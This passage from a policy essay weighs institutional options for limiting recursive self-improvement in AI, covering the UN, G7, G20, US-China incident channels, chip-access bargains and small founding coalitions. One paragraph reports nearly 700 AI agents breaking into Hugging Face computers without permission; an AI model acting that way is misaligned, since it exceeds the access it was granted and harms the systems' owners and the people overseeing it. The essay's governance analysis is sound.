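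When the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, it thought it was too early for an agency and preferred lighter measures such as the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. But it accepted that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. RSI fits that description better than most uses of AI, because only a few companies are close to it. The advisory body did not specify how serious the risks must become or who should decide, so a government that opposes an agency can keep arguing that it is too early.

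### The UN, the G7 or the G20

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he personally preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, DCNews reports. He wanted to keep other options open so that people wouldn't reject the body just because it belonged to the UN. DCNews interprets this as a reference to President Trump's reluctance to work through the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 group of rich democracies and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because he considers both groups more focused than the UN.

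*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) argues that without the UN, national and regional efforts will overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. It also warns that regional organisations, particularly in the Global South, may oppose global rules that ignore their concerns. Guterres says countries exposed to a technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

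These are good reasons to let every country help write the rules, but they don't require all 193 UN members to vote within days on whether a developer must stop. At the IAEA, a board already decides most urgent questions on behalf of a much larger membership. The IAEA also keeps the details of its inspections confidential, so an institution can have many members without giving them all access to secrets. Companies and governments would still worry that an inspector might take ideas back to their own country.

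Taiwan is another obstacle to putting the institution inside the UN, because it isn't a member and China keeps it out of UN agencies. Without Taiwan's cooperation, an agency that tracked chips couldn't track them from the factories there. The WTO, which isn't a UN agency, admits Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an independent AI organisation could copy that arrangement if China agreed.

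The biggest obstacle to a UN agency is the lack of American consent. Trump repeated his objection at a summit in Shenzhen in November, rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The G7 can meet quickly and includes the United States, Britain, France and Japan. In June 2026 its leaders discussed AI in Évian, France, with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brookings reports that, apart from child safety, the AI talks centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. But the G7 doesn't include China. The United States also takes over its presidency in 2027, so Trump's government will largely set the agenda.

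The G20 includes China, as well as India, Brazil and the African Union, and it has created an institution quickly before. In April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the world's banks. They did this by expanding an existing forum, without waiting for a treaty. The board can't give orders to any country, but regulators can use it to compare sensitive information. A similar board for AI could compare developers' progress towards the threshold and warn governments when one crossed it. Both the United States and China would have to agree to create it, because the G20 works by consensus.

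### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have been talking about AI since 2023, with long interruptions. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss AI systems that might escape control. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

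The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries in spring 2026. Before the leaders met in Washington in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements the governments then published. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, though the American statement refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

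| Subject | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both put it in writing in September |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both put it in writing in September |
| What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert | No public details |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected it |
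| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent described an agreement on television on 20 November |
| A limit on RSI | No commitment |

No written statement after the Shenzhen talks mentioned the military agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. A spoken understanding can still influence leaders in a crisis, but without a text nobody can show that a leader has broken it.

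The incident channel is closer to being useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff it. Triolo suggests assigning technical experts from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. He thinks one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission, as nearly 700 agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

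A developer could cross a self-improvement threshold without breaking into anything, so a channel that only handles accidents would not cover it. The US and Chinese governments would have to add a duty to report the crossing itself, and to agree on that duty they would need the common tests that Bessent mentioned in his speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his view that the talks should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

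Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to refuse a halt. The United States also keeps trying to slow China down. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

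Direct talks have advantages over a UN negotiation because the only two countries whose consent is essential are already taking part, and they can exchange secrets without showing them to anyone else. But if both governments decided to ignore a crossing, no third country would have a right to find out.

### Access as well as limits

China wants to lead its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Brookings reports that Chinese officials describe the organisation mainly as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. According to Asia Times (2026), 28 nations, most of them from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at the same conference.

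An organisation built around cooperation on innovation would have to change a great deal to restrain self-improvement. China would have to let foreign inspectors examine its own developers, and American companies would have to accept a body that China had designed. The organisation might be better suited to helping countries without frontier developers test the models they buy.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and AI and has 24 signatories. Countries don't have to choose one camp, and Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan have both joined Pax Silica and signed the leaders' call. The danger is that the two powers' organisations adopt different thresholds, and a country then accepts whichever set gives it access to more chips.

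In consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit in November asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

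An agency could offer help with these things in return for accepting its limits, as nuclear agreements do with peaceful technology. But handing over equipment without monitoring its use can weaken those limits. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A regional pool of 1,000 H100 chips could likewise complete a training run at the draft treaty's cap in about a month. The agency could avoid this by running the pools itself and giving scientists remote access. A hospital in Kenya could then train a diagnostic model while the agency checked for forbidden work.

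This would cost the leading countries money, but it would give others a reason to join even if they don't fear superintelligence. It would also address the suspicion that the limits exist to protect a few countries' lead. Developing countries would want the promised access written into the treaty itself, with a budget, because a voluntary fund could disappear once the founders had the limits they wanted.

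### Starting with a few countries

Governments have often started arrangements in small groups and opened them to others later. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty took effect in October, and more than 100 other countries eventually joined. France and China refused and continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

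In 1996 the General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including those underground. It still hasn't taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it haven't. A narrow first agreement can therefore last for decades without the broader one that was supposed to follow.

The IAEA also began small. Eight countries, led by the United States, worked on the first draft of its statute. They then brought in others, including the Soviet Union and India, before a conference of about 80 countries approved the final text in 1956.

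The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but banks are wary of dealing with countries on its public lists of poor performers. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged every UN member to follow the task force's standards. This is probably the closest precedent for a small group of countries that sets AI rules and later gains UN support. However, the UN took 16 years to endorse the standards fully, and some countries still resent rules they had no part in writing.

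For AI, the United States and China could start by agreeing on one measure of research automation and a duty to tell each other when a developer crosses the threshold. Neither would trust the other's calculations, so experts from a country acceptable to both could check them. Singapore, which belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and signed the leaders' call, is one possibility. Any country that accepted the same checks could then join the agreement.

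The founders would have little reason to share power once the system worked, so the founding agreement should state when other countries can join, how many council seats they will have, and when the organisation must report to the UN. The organisation could remain legally separate from the UN, as the OPCW does under a cooperation agreement.

The countries that signed the leaders' call could also begin without the United States or China. They could pay for inspectors, publish a provisional threshold and test their methods on developers that volunteered. They couldn't stop an American or Chinese company, and the scheme might never become more than voluntary. But if a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, the two governments could use inspectors who already had some experience instead of spending the next two years setting up an agency.
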